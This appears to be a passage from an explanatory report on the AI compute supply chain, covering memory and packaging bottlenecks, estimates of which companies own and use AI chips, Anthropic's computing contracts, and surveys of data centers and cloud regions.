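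Long contracts favor large buyers. SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 major customers that cover at least half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026). Nvidia's share of the world's HBM supply had already risen from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025. A new chip designer with an excellent product and access to TSMC's factories might still be unable to buy enough memory to produce it in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that memory also rose from 52% of the four designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

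### Packaging expansion and electricity

TSMC's packaging has become more reliable as capacity has grown. By May 2026, more than 98% of packages passed their tests, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. Fewer failures would add almost no output, so further growth has to come from new production lines. The equipment for those lines takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

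TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity is expanding very fast on any estimate, but the estimates differ. UDN's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期* reports an investment firm's forecast from early 2026, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports a later one from the Taiwanese press.

| Date | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
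| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |
| End of 2026 | 140,000 | UDN |
| End of 2027 | 170,000 | UDN |
| During 2027 | At least 200,000 | Chen |
| End of 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

Even so, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called packaging capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026, according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). Some customers are turning to other packagers. Intel's competing technology could handle the equivalent of 40,000 to 45,000 wafers a month in 2028, according to Taiwanese analysts cited in TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026). That would be about a sixth of TSMC's planned capacity.

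Logic wafers may run short next. If TSMC used 260,000 packaging wafers a month for chips like the B200, it would need about 230,000 logic wafers, or nearly two-thirds of the world's advanced supply in late 2025. That is more than AI companies could get by outbidding a few phone makers. TSMC is also adding logic capacity, and expects output on its newest process, 2 nanometers, to grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028 (Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026)). Whether logic becomes a bottleneck therefore depends on whether its capacity keeps up with packaging capacity.

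A shortage of electricity could also prevent new chips from being used. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked data centers with enough power. A rough calculation suggests this problem will get worse. At 15 chips per wafer, 130,000 packaging wafers a month would produce about 23 million B200-sized chips a year. A B200 draws about a kilowatt, so these chips would need about 23 gigawatts, not counting cooling and networking. Stanford HAI puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at 29.6 gigawatts.

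Wei gave the opposite account in January 2026, saying he had asked the cloud companies about power and they had told him that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but buyers' behavior supports him to some extent. If every large buyer already had more chips than it could power, few would commit to buying memory for 2027 and 2028. Both accounts are probably right about different companies. Component supply limits how many chips exist, and access to power affects which owners can switch them on soonest.

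### New factories outside Taiwan

TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona factory in the last quarter of 2024, on the family of processes that the B200 uses. In October 2025 Nvidia displayed the first wafer made there for Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B200. TSMC plans to start 3-nanometer production at a second Arizona factory in 2027 and to have a third, for 2-nanometer and later processes, by the end of the decade.

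TSMC doesn't publish current output for its Arizona site. In 2022 it said its first two factories there would eventually make more than 600,000 wafers a year. That is equivalent to about 16% of the world's 2025 supply of advanced wafers, which was about 3.8 million according to the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The share will be smaller by the time both factories reach full capacity, because TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. It is building or extending nine factories a year in total, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2 nm'de gaza basıyor* (2026). TSMC has said that about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and more advanced chips will be in Arizona once all its planned factories there are complete.

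The Arizona factories don't yet end American chip designers' dependence on Taiwan. TecnoAndroid reports that, as of September 2026, the finished wafers went by air to Taiwan because TSMC did all its packaging there. TSMC plans to add packaging in Arizona, and Amkor is building a plant nearby that it expects to open in 2028. SK hynix broke ground on a packaging plant for AI memory in Indiana in August 2026. Until such plants open, a blockade of Taiwan would stop B200 production in Arizona almost as surely as in Taiwan.

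Japan and Europe are further behind in making AI processors. TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, started production in late 2024, but it uses older processes suited to car and camera chips. In February 2026 TSMC said it planned to make 3-nanometer chips at a second factory there. A Japanese company, Rapidus, aims to mass-produce 2-nanometer chips from 2027, though it has never run a commercial factory. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, Germany, should open in 2027 and will also use older processes. The factories using older processes could ease a shortage of car chips, but they would not produce processors like the B200's. Japan and Europe influence AI hardware mainly through the machines and materials they already supply.

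### Pax Silica and the loss of Taiwan's output

The United States has tried to organize these countries through Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a declaration that Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea also signed. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. Members agree to coordinate investment, protect sensitive technology and reduce their dependence on suppliers that could cut them off, which in practice mainly means China.

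The Pax Silica declaration isn't binding, so no member has to build a factory or refuse a sale. The founding signatories included the home countries of the two largest HBM makers and of many leading materials suppliers. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which have the tightest chokepoints in EUV machines and advanced fabrication respectively, took part in the launch but didn't sign. Pax Silica could still help if it speeds up the building of new packaging and memory plants, since packaging and memory have limited AI chip production most.

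Estimates of what the world would lose if Taiwan's output stopped vary widely, mainly because they cover different events. In *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a year without Taiwan's foundries would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing the foundries permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion in its first year, roughly 10% of the world's output. That figure also includes disrupted trade, sanctions and financial losses, so it is a poor measure of the loss from chips alone. The 2021 estimate measures that loss more directly, but it predates the AI boom and is probably much too low now.

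Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if nearly all new production stopped for a year, the world would end the year with about 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had. Existing chips would keep working, so the companies with the most chips when production stopped would keep their lead, and newcomers would have to rent from them. China would lose less of its expected growth than the United States, because it makes some of its own AI chips and has less access to TSMC's.

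## Estimates of who owns and uses AI chips

No company publishes a full count of its AI chips, so researchers infer the numbers from revenue, prices and electricity use. Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimates, in three datasets covering which chips companies have sold, who owns them and which developers use them. Google owns far more AI compute than any other company and OpenAI owns almost none, but OpenAI may well use more than Google's laboratory, Google DeepMind.

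### From revenue to chip counts

Dividing a chipmaker's revenue by the average price of its chips gives a rough count of the chips it has sold. Nvidia reported revenue of $111 billion from computing products in the nine months to October 2025, and its executives often tell investors roughly how much came from each generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data takes prices from press reports and analysts.

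By this method, the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, had brought in about $126 billion by October 2025. At $30,000 a chip,

$126 billion ÷ $30,000 = 4.2 million chips.

At $25,000 a chip the same revenue would mean 5 million, and there is some evidence for either price.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and the equivalent of 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch AI's full model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so measured in H100e, the model is 0.3 million too high for Hopper and about 1.15 million too low for Blackwell. Its total may therefore be around 850,000 H100e too low, which is about 5% of the world total, or less if some of the missing chips were weaker versions of Blackwell.

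Google's TPUs are harder to count because Google uses them itself or rents them out. Epoch AI works from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design the TPU and orders it from TSMC. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom processors and perhaps 90% of those went to Google, so Google spent about $12 billion. Nobody publishes the price of a TPU either, so Epoch AI estimates what each model costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

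price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin).

A chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 at a 60% margin and $2,000 at a 50% margin. If Google paid the lower price, it got 25% more chips for the same money.

The estimates for Amazon have been the least reliable. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, Amazon's main AI processor, based largely on evidence about the data centers that house them. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Since a Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's computing power, the estimate was too high by the equivalent of about 730,000 H100s.

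### Reconciling the world totals

Published totals for the world's AI compute range from 15 million to 20 million H100e, mostly because they describe different dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that release to January 8, 2026, when Nvidia's latest results ran only to October. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September 2025 and 20 million by the end of December. Stanford HAI gives 17.1 million. If the total grew steadily between Epoch AI's two dates, it would have passed 17.1 million in late October, so Stanford HAI may have used data that ended then.

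The 16 million figure also serves as an estimate of the chips running at the end of December. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers chips to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips must then reach a data center and be installed. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that installation took about three months, though it later cut this to weeks. If the whole industry takes one quarter to get chips running after a sale, the chips sold by September were running by the end of December. If it takes two quarters, only about 12 million H100e were running.

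Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from these totals, but this matters little because most of the stock is less than two years old. It also doesn't count chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold. Its intervals for individual chip models typically run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it, so the difference between 16 and 17 million isn't meaningful in itself.

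### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data divides Nvidia's sales among buyers, starting with Nvidia's statements to investors. Nvidia reported, for example, that the five American hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter to January 2026. The *Methodology* then uses analysts' estimates to give each company a share. Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, equal to just over a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue.

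Epoch AI adjusts these shares when they don't fit other evidence. Analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue. If that share had stayed constant in 2025, Meta would have spent a smaller part of its capital budget on Nvidia hardware just as it was expanding its AI data centers, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It also assumes that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than other buyers and therefore get 3% to 6% more chips per dollar than the average price implies. It attributes all of Google's TPUs to Google and all of Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon.

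Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Part of the increase may be artificial, because the data cover TPUs only from 2023 and Amazon's chips only from 2024, so the early figure leaves out some older chips that these companies owned. But at least some of the rise is real, since Google's TPU fleet grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's AI compute tripled.

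Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had computing power equal to about 5 million H100s (H100e), or 25% of the world total. TPUs made up nearly 4 million of that. Meta had about 2.3 million H100e and CoreWeave about 850,000. xAI, since bought by SpaceX and renamed SpaceXAI, had about 550,000 in its two main data centers.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the total, or about a million H100e. This excludes chips smuggled past American export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025. Counting them would raise China's share to about 6.5% to 13%, still well below Google's. The world total wouldn't change, because Nvidia's sales already include these chips. Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, which would raise their share of use but not of ownership.

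Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "owner" loosely. It attributes a data center to the company that controls it, even if outside investors own part of it or lenders hold the chips as collateral. This is reasonable for a study of who controls compute, but the figures don't measure the companies' assets.

### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the capacity that the five American developers with the most compute have available for research, training and inference. The last column divides each central estimate by 16 million H100e, the likely stock in operation.

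| Developer | Compute in December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The figure for Google DeepMind shows how much guesswork some of these estimates need. Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69% were running:

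5.0 million × 0.69 ≈ 3.4 million.

Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half, mainly to answer requests from business customers, and that DeepMind accounts for 57% of the other half. Its share of the whole is then

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46,

and 46% of 3.4 million is about 1.6 million. The two guesses could be badly wrong. DeepMind could plausibly account for anything from 20% to 60% of the cloud half and from 40% to 80% of the other half, which largely explains why the interval is so wide. Meta's interval is wide for a similar reason. Perhaps half of its chips choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta doesn't publish the split.

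The estimate for OpenAI is much firmer because the company disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million of them. A GB200, the most common version of Blackwell, needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e. A fleet of only GB200s would come to 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's fleet matches the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, which gives 1.74 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million, so the estimate doesn't depend on the power figure alone.

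Anthropic's figure comes partly from a memo by its competitor OpenAI, which told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. One possible explanation is that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year. It also uses many TPUs and Trainium chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's.

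Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. If chips take two quarters to install, the world total falls to 12 million, but the estimates for Google and Meta fall too, so the five would still have used slightly less than half. Most AI compute was used for other purposes, such as ranking posts and advertisements, running open-weight models or serving smaller developers.

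### Which rankings hold up

Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI may have had a narrow lead in compute over Google DeepMind, that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI, and that SpaceXAI was probably fifth. A rough calculation from the intervals supports this. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute than Google DeepMind, about a 90% chance that it had more than Anthropic, and about a 95% chance that it had more than Meta's laboratory. There is about a 70% chance that Anthropic was ahead of Meta. The leader was probably OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but there is little basis for choosing between them.

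The chance that OpenAI has more compute than Anthropic is probably higher than the estimated 90%. The calculations for both companies use the same figures for Nvidia's chips, so an error in those would move both estimates in the same direction. The definitions also favor Anthropic. Its total includes the compute that cloud companies use to sell access to Claude, roughly 10% of the figure, while OpenAI's leaves out the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which could add up to 25%. The table implies that OpenAI has 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. Leaving out such compute for both companies raises the ratio to 1.6, and including it for both raises it to as much as 1.8.

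The ranking may have changed since December 2025. Epoch AI estimates that by mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e, of which SpaceXAI could use about 1.1 million. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $6.8 billion in all of 2025.

### Renting from competitors

A developer that rents chips can use them much as an owner would until the contract ends, choosing which models to train and which customers to serve. The owner decides who gets the next data center and at what price. It also runs the building, so it could physically cut a customer off, though that would usually break a contract. Figures on use are therefore a better guide to who can deploy a powerful model now than figures on ownership, which are more useful for judging who can withhold compute later.

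OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and several of the companies that own it develop competing models. Anthropic's main suppliers in 2025 were Amazon and Google. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* reports that Anthropic warns in its stock market listing prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors. The three also control much of Anthropic's access to customers, since 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud platforms, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.

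Amazon has little formal power over Anthropic. Its stake can't exceed 12%, its shares carry no votes, and it has no seat on the board. Amazon also has strong reasons to keep supplying Anthropic, which is by far the largest outside user of its Trainium chips and owes Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036. The more realistic risk is probably that a supplier favors its own laboratory when chips are scarce. Google already has to divide its TPUs between DeepMind and customers such as Anthropic.

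SpaceX has gone from using nearly all of its compute to renting out a large part of it. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e, and part of its larger neighbor, Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. It also agreed to rent Google 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 for $920 million a month. If these are Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100e, and Google is paying

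$920 million ÷ (280,000 × 730 hours) = $4.50 per H100e-hour.

Meta was probably paying $1.20 to $1.50 under the long contracts it signed in 2025. The largest owner of AI compute is willing to pay three times as much to rent from a competitor, which is good evidence of a shortage.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on the cloud companies. It has written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It is also starting to lease chips directly and place them in data centers that other companies build and operate, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Broadcom aims to supply it with a gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, or about 600,000 chips. These would equal roughly 1.4 million H100e, more than Anthropic's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Leasing gives Anthropic more control over how it uses the chips, but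 Google still designs the TPUs.

### The contracts of 2026

Reuters saw a confidential version of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026. It listed at least $518 billion of planned spending with six partners.

| Partner | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | – | Equipment leases that neither side can cancel without a default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
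| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| SpaceX | Up to $84.5 billion | To 2029 | Mostly cancelable at 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Not cancelable unless Microsoft breaches the contract |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | – | – |

The amounts for Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to about $414 billion, or 80% of the total, which matches the share that Reuters describes as non-cancelable or payable regardless of how much Anthropic uses.

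Later estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments are higher. By October, the agreements with SpaceX had grown to as much as $120.5 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed the public version of the prospectus on October 26 with the total blacked out. Fortune put the commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. MarketWatch arrived at $807 billion by adding potential spending to firm commitments, so its figure is a poor measure of what Anthropic must pay.

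Even Anthropic's firm commitments depend on rapid growth. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, while Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was at an annual rate of about $46 billion. That revenue was growing extremely fast, and Anthropic says customers wanted more than its compute could serve. But if demand stalled, Anthropic would still owe most of the money.

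Other developers are also spending heavily on compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company expects its compute to cost $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Meta owns more chips than OpenAI rents, but in 2025 it also agreed to rent capacity from CoreWeave for $14.2 billion, Google for $10 billion and Nebius, a smaller cloud company, for $3 billion.

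### The capital spending behind them

Cloud companies have to buy chips and build data centers before they can collect most of this rent. Microsoft's capital spending in 2025 was about $110 billion, Google's about $90 billion and Meta's $72 billion. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November. Amazon spent more than any of them, but part of its budget went on warehouses for its retail business. Epoch AI expects the industry's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American GDP. This spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the expansion.

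OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead by supposing that the two start with 20% of the world's compute, close to the 18% in its later estimates, and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)^t,

which reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in just under five. They couldn't keep growing faster than the world's stock for long after that. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for cheaper chips. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

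## Surveys of data centers and cloud regions

Company accounts show who pays for AI chips but rarely where the chips are. Location matters because data centers depend on local authorities and utilities for land, permits and electricity, and because governments can enforce their laws most easily at home.

The simplest surveys count data centers, but such a count is a poor guide to AI compute. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports 5,427 data centers in the United States. Most data centers do ordinary work such as storing files and running websites, and a small server hall counts as much as the largest AI site. If all 5,427 were as big as Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, they would need about 5,100 gigawatts, more than 170 times the capacity of all the world's AI data centers. Epoch AI therefore counts only sites with hardware specialized for AI, and treats neighboring buildings as one data center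 if they have the same hardware owner or operator.

### AI supercomputers

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, looked for individual machines large enough to train AI models. They searched the web for company announcements and checked existing lists, including the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that depends on voluntary submissions. A system qualified if it was on a single campus and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. They found 501 such systems from the start of 2019 to early 2025 and recorded each one's chips, owner, location and power use where they could.

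Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world total, based on comparisons with chip production and the largest companies' chip stocks. Coverage is also uneven. They found about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's, and they probably found a larger share of government machines, since governments publish more about their projects. Coverage is better for the largest known training runs, and the dataset includes about half of the systems used for the top 25.

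In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in the dataset and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one when measured in 16-bit arithmetic. In H100 equivalents, which count 8-bit arithmetic where a chip supports it, the United States had 850,000, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000, so the American lead over China was nearly eight to one. The two ratios probably differ because older chips gain less from the switch to 8-bit arithmetic.

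The shares would be badly wrong if Chinese systems were much harder to find. Suppose the dataset covers 15% of American compute but only 5% of Chinese compute. The true ratio would then be

(75 ÷ 0.15) ÷ (15 ÷ 0.05) = 1.7 to 1.

Epoch AI's ownership estimates make this unlikely, since they rely on sales rather than announcements and still give Chinese companies only 5% to 13% of the world total. The dataset is less reliable on changes over time. China's share rose to about 40% in early 2022 before falling to 15%, and Pilz and colleagues don't know whether the rise was real.

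The growth rates come from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened. Their computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, because owners installed 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip was 1.6 times as fast. Power use grew more slowly, doubling every year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Summit, a US government machine that led in 2019, drew 13 megawatts, and xAI's Colossus drew about 300 megawatts in March 2025.

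If power use had kept doubling every year from there, the largest site would have drawn about 950 megawatts by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts. This figure covers only the computing equipment, while Pilz and colleagues included cooling, so growth has been somewhat faster than their trend.

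Growth in computing power at the largest site has apparently sped up more. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. However, the trend rests on only ten past records, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, which describes the calculation. The calculation also measures computing power in H100 equivalents, which favors newer chips.

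Companies built most of the new machines, and their share of the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. By then the largest known public machine, El Capitan in California, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. Governments can still rent compute from companies, but few could train a leading model on machines they own.

### Estimating a site's capacity from satellite images

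Announcements often give a data center's final size years before it opens, so Epoch AI checks what developers have actually built. It finds sites through news and satellite images, then combines more detailed images with building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that cooling equipment makes large sites recognizable. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a large site needs so much cooling that the equipment stands outside the buildings or on the roof. Analysts can identify the type of cooler and count the units and their fans.

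If an image shows 400 cooling units that can each remove a megawatt of heat, the site can run at most 400 megawatts of computing equipment, or about 330 if a sixth of the units are spares. The permit for the site's substation or generators gives a second estimate. If the two estimates differ, the lower one is probably closer to what the site can run today, since a developer may install coolers before the power arrives, or the reverse.

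Colossus 2 shows how analysts get from power to compute. It had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment in September 2026. At 2,090 watts for each GB200, that is enough for

946 million ÷ 2,090 ≈ 453,000 chips.

Each chip counts as 2.53 H100e, so the site would have about 1.15 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 1.11 million, assuming the site uses two closely related chips, the B200 and B300. The same power would run only about 650,000 H100s, so getting the chip generation wrong would distort the estimate more than miscounting a few coolers. SpaceXAI has disclosed the type and number of its chips, which makes this estimate firmer than most. Colossus 2 alone has more compute than Pilz and colleagues found in the United States, China and the European Union together 18 months earlier.

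Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 megawatts in the first quarter of 2027 and to have cost about $58 billion by then. It may still not regain first place, because large expansions are planned at several other sites.

Satellite images can't show who uses a site or whether its racks are full. SpaceXAI owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes programming software, also use them, and an analyst could learn that only from the companies. Outsiders can check only part of how these surveys are made. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, while SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and keeps it private.

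According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's Horinger data center in northern China has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, or roughly 78,000 H100 equivalents. This is good evidence that Horinger doesn't match the largest American sites, but weaker evidence about China's total compute, because Chinese companies could spread their chips over many smaller sites that are harder to spot.

### Which chips cloud customers can rent

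Cloud companies list the chips available in each region where customers can choose to run their work. Lehdonvirta and colleagues used these lists for their October 2023 census and divided countries into three groups. The "Compute North" consisted of the 17 countries with Nvidia A100 or H100 chips, which are suited to training models. The "Compute South" consisted of another 13 countries that had only older chips, which were good enough for running finished models. All other countries, the "Compute Desert", had no AI chips in the public cloud.

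Ten experts interviewed for the study also discussed why the best chips were mostly in the United States. Export controls explain the chips' absence from China but not from Brazil or Switzerland. Several experts pointed to economies of scale. Few customers train large models, and those who do can usually send the work to an American data center without losing much speed, so cloud companies have little reason to build training clusters everywhere. Distance matters more for running a model, because an application such as a voice assistant feels slow if the server is far from the user. If this is right, the countries in the second group could get many more chips as AI use grows without hosting much training.

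Hawkins and colleagues repeated the census and added three European providers, bringing the total to nine companies with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports the results.

| | October 2023 census | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with training-grade chips | 17 | 24 |
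| Countries with chips for running models only | 13 | 9 |
| American regions with AI chips | 22 | 26 |
| Chinese regions with AI chips | 27 | 22 |

Training-grade chips reached more countries, but a direct comparison is unreliable because the providers changed. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with AI chips in 2023, but Brazil was the only South American country left in the later study. The number of Chinese regions also fell, even though Chinese companies were adding chips quickly. Cloud companies may have retired old chips, or the later study may have used a stricter list.

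Because the census doesn't count chips, a country needs only one region with an A100 to enter the top group. A thousand A100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 25 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. "Training-grade" therefore means that local developers can train some models, but not necessarily that a frontier developer could work there.

*The geography of AI compute*, from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, accepts the same limitation in return for data that anyone can collect cheaply. The OECD has since automated the count with software that queries cloud companies' systems for the chips offered in each availability zone, a subdivision of a region. The software sorts the chips by whether they can train, adapt or only run a model. Each zone gets the rank of its best chip, so a zone with a handful of A100s ranks as high as one with thousands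 of B300s. The software's first version also leaves out Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Colossus 2 isn't a public cloud region, so neither survey includes it. The cloud surveys are most useful for finding where an ordinary company or university can rent compute, but the satellite estimates are better for finding where a frontier developer could train its next model.

### American companies in other countries' data centers

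Richardson and colleagues reviewed data centers outside the United States by asking an AI search tool about government-backed computing projects in 193 countries, then checking the sources by hand. They found projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in all. They recorded who operated, paid for and owned each project, and who supplied its hardware.

| Role of American companies | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
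|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Any role, including owner, funder or hardware supplier | 27% | 68% | 93% |

Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which accounted for 5% of the investment, though missing data from China probably makes these figures too low. In 26 countries, the identified operators included American companies but no Chinese ones, and in eight they included Chinese companies but no American ones. Every AI project whose processors Richardson and colleagues could identify used at least some American-designed processors.

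They then estimated how much of the world's compute the American government could claim authority over. The research firm Synergy puts 54% of the world's capacity in the United States, and American companies operate 48% of the investment elsewhere, so

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76.

This 76% is rough and probably too high in one respect, because the formula applies the 48% to all foreign capacity, including China's, and American companies run very little of China's. If China has 15% of the world total and American companies run none of it, the result falls to 69%. But some of the operators that Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify must be American. Synergy's figure also covers large data centers of every kind, and the American share of AI compute is higher.

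Existing law falls well short of giving Washington control over all this. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever they store it. *Sovereign Compute*, by ciphertalk, recounts that Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that it couldn't guarantee to keep data stored in France from the American authorities. But the power to demand data doesn't include the power to decide which models a customer may train. Richardson and colleagues think operators could keep records of their customers' computing and enforce limits on it, probably after Washington had negotiated with the host countries.

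### Whose territory, whose company, whose chips

Hawkins and colleagues' three levels of compute sovereignty provide a test of who controls a site. The host government can inspect or shut down the site, the home government of its owner or operator can give that company orders, and the chip supplier's government can block sales of replacements and upgrades.

Few countries have their own AI data centers, cloud companies and chips. According to ITPro, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries host AI data centers run by their own cloud companies. The European countries depend on foreign chips, and China has replaced only some of its Nvidia chips with its own. Even the United States has most of its chips made in Taiwan.

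| Site | Territory | Company | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | United States | SpaceXAI (American) | Nvidia (American) |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | United Arab Emirates | G42 (Emirati) builds; OpenAI and Oracle (American) to operate | Nvidia (American) |
| Industrial AI Cloud, Munich | Germany | Deutsche Telekom (German) | Nvidia (American) |
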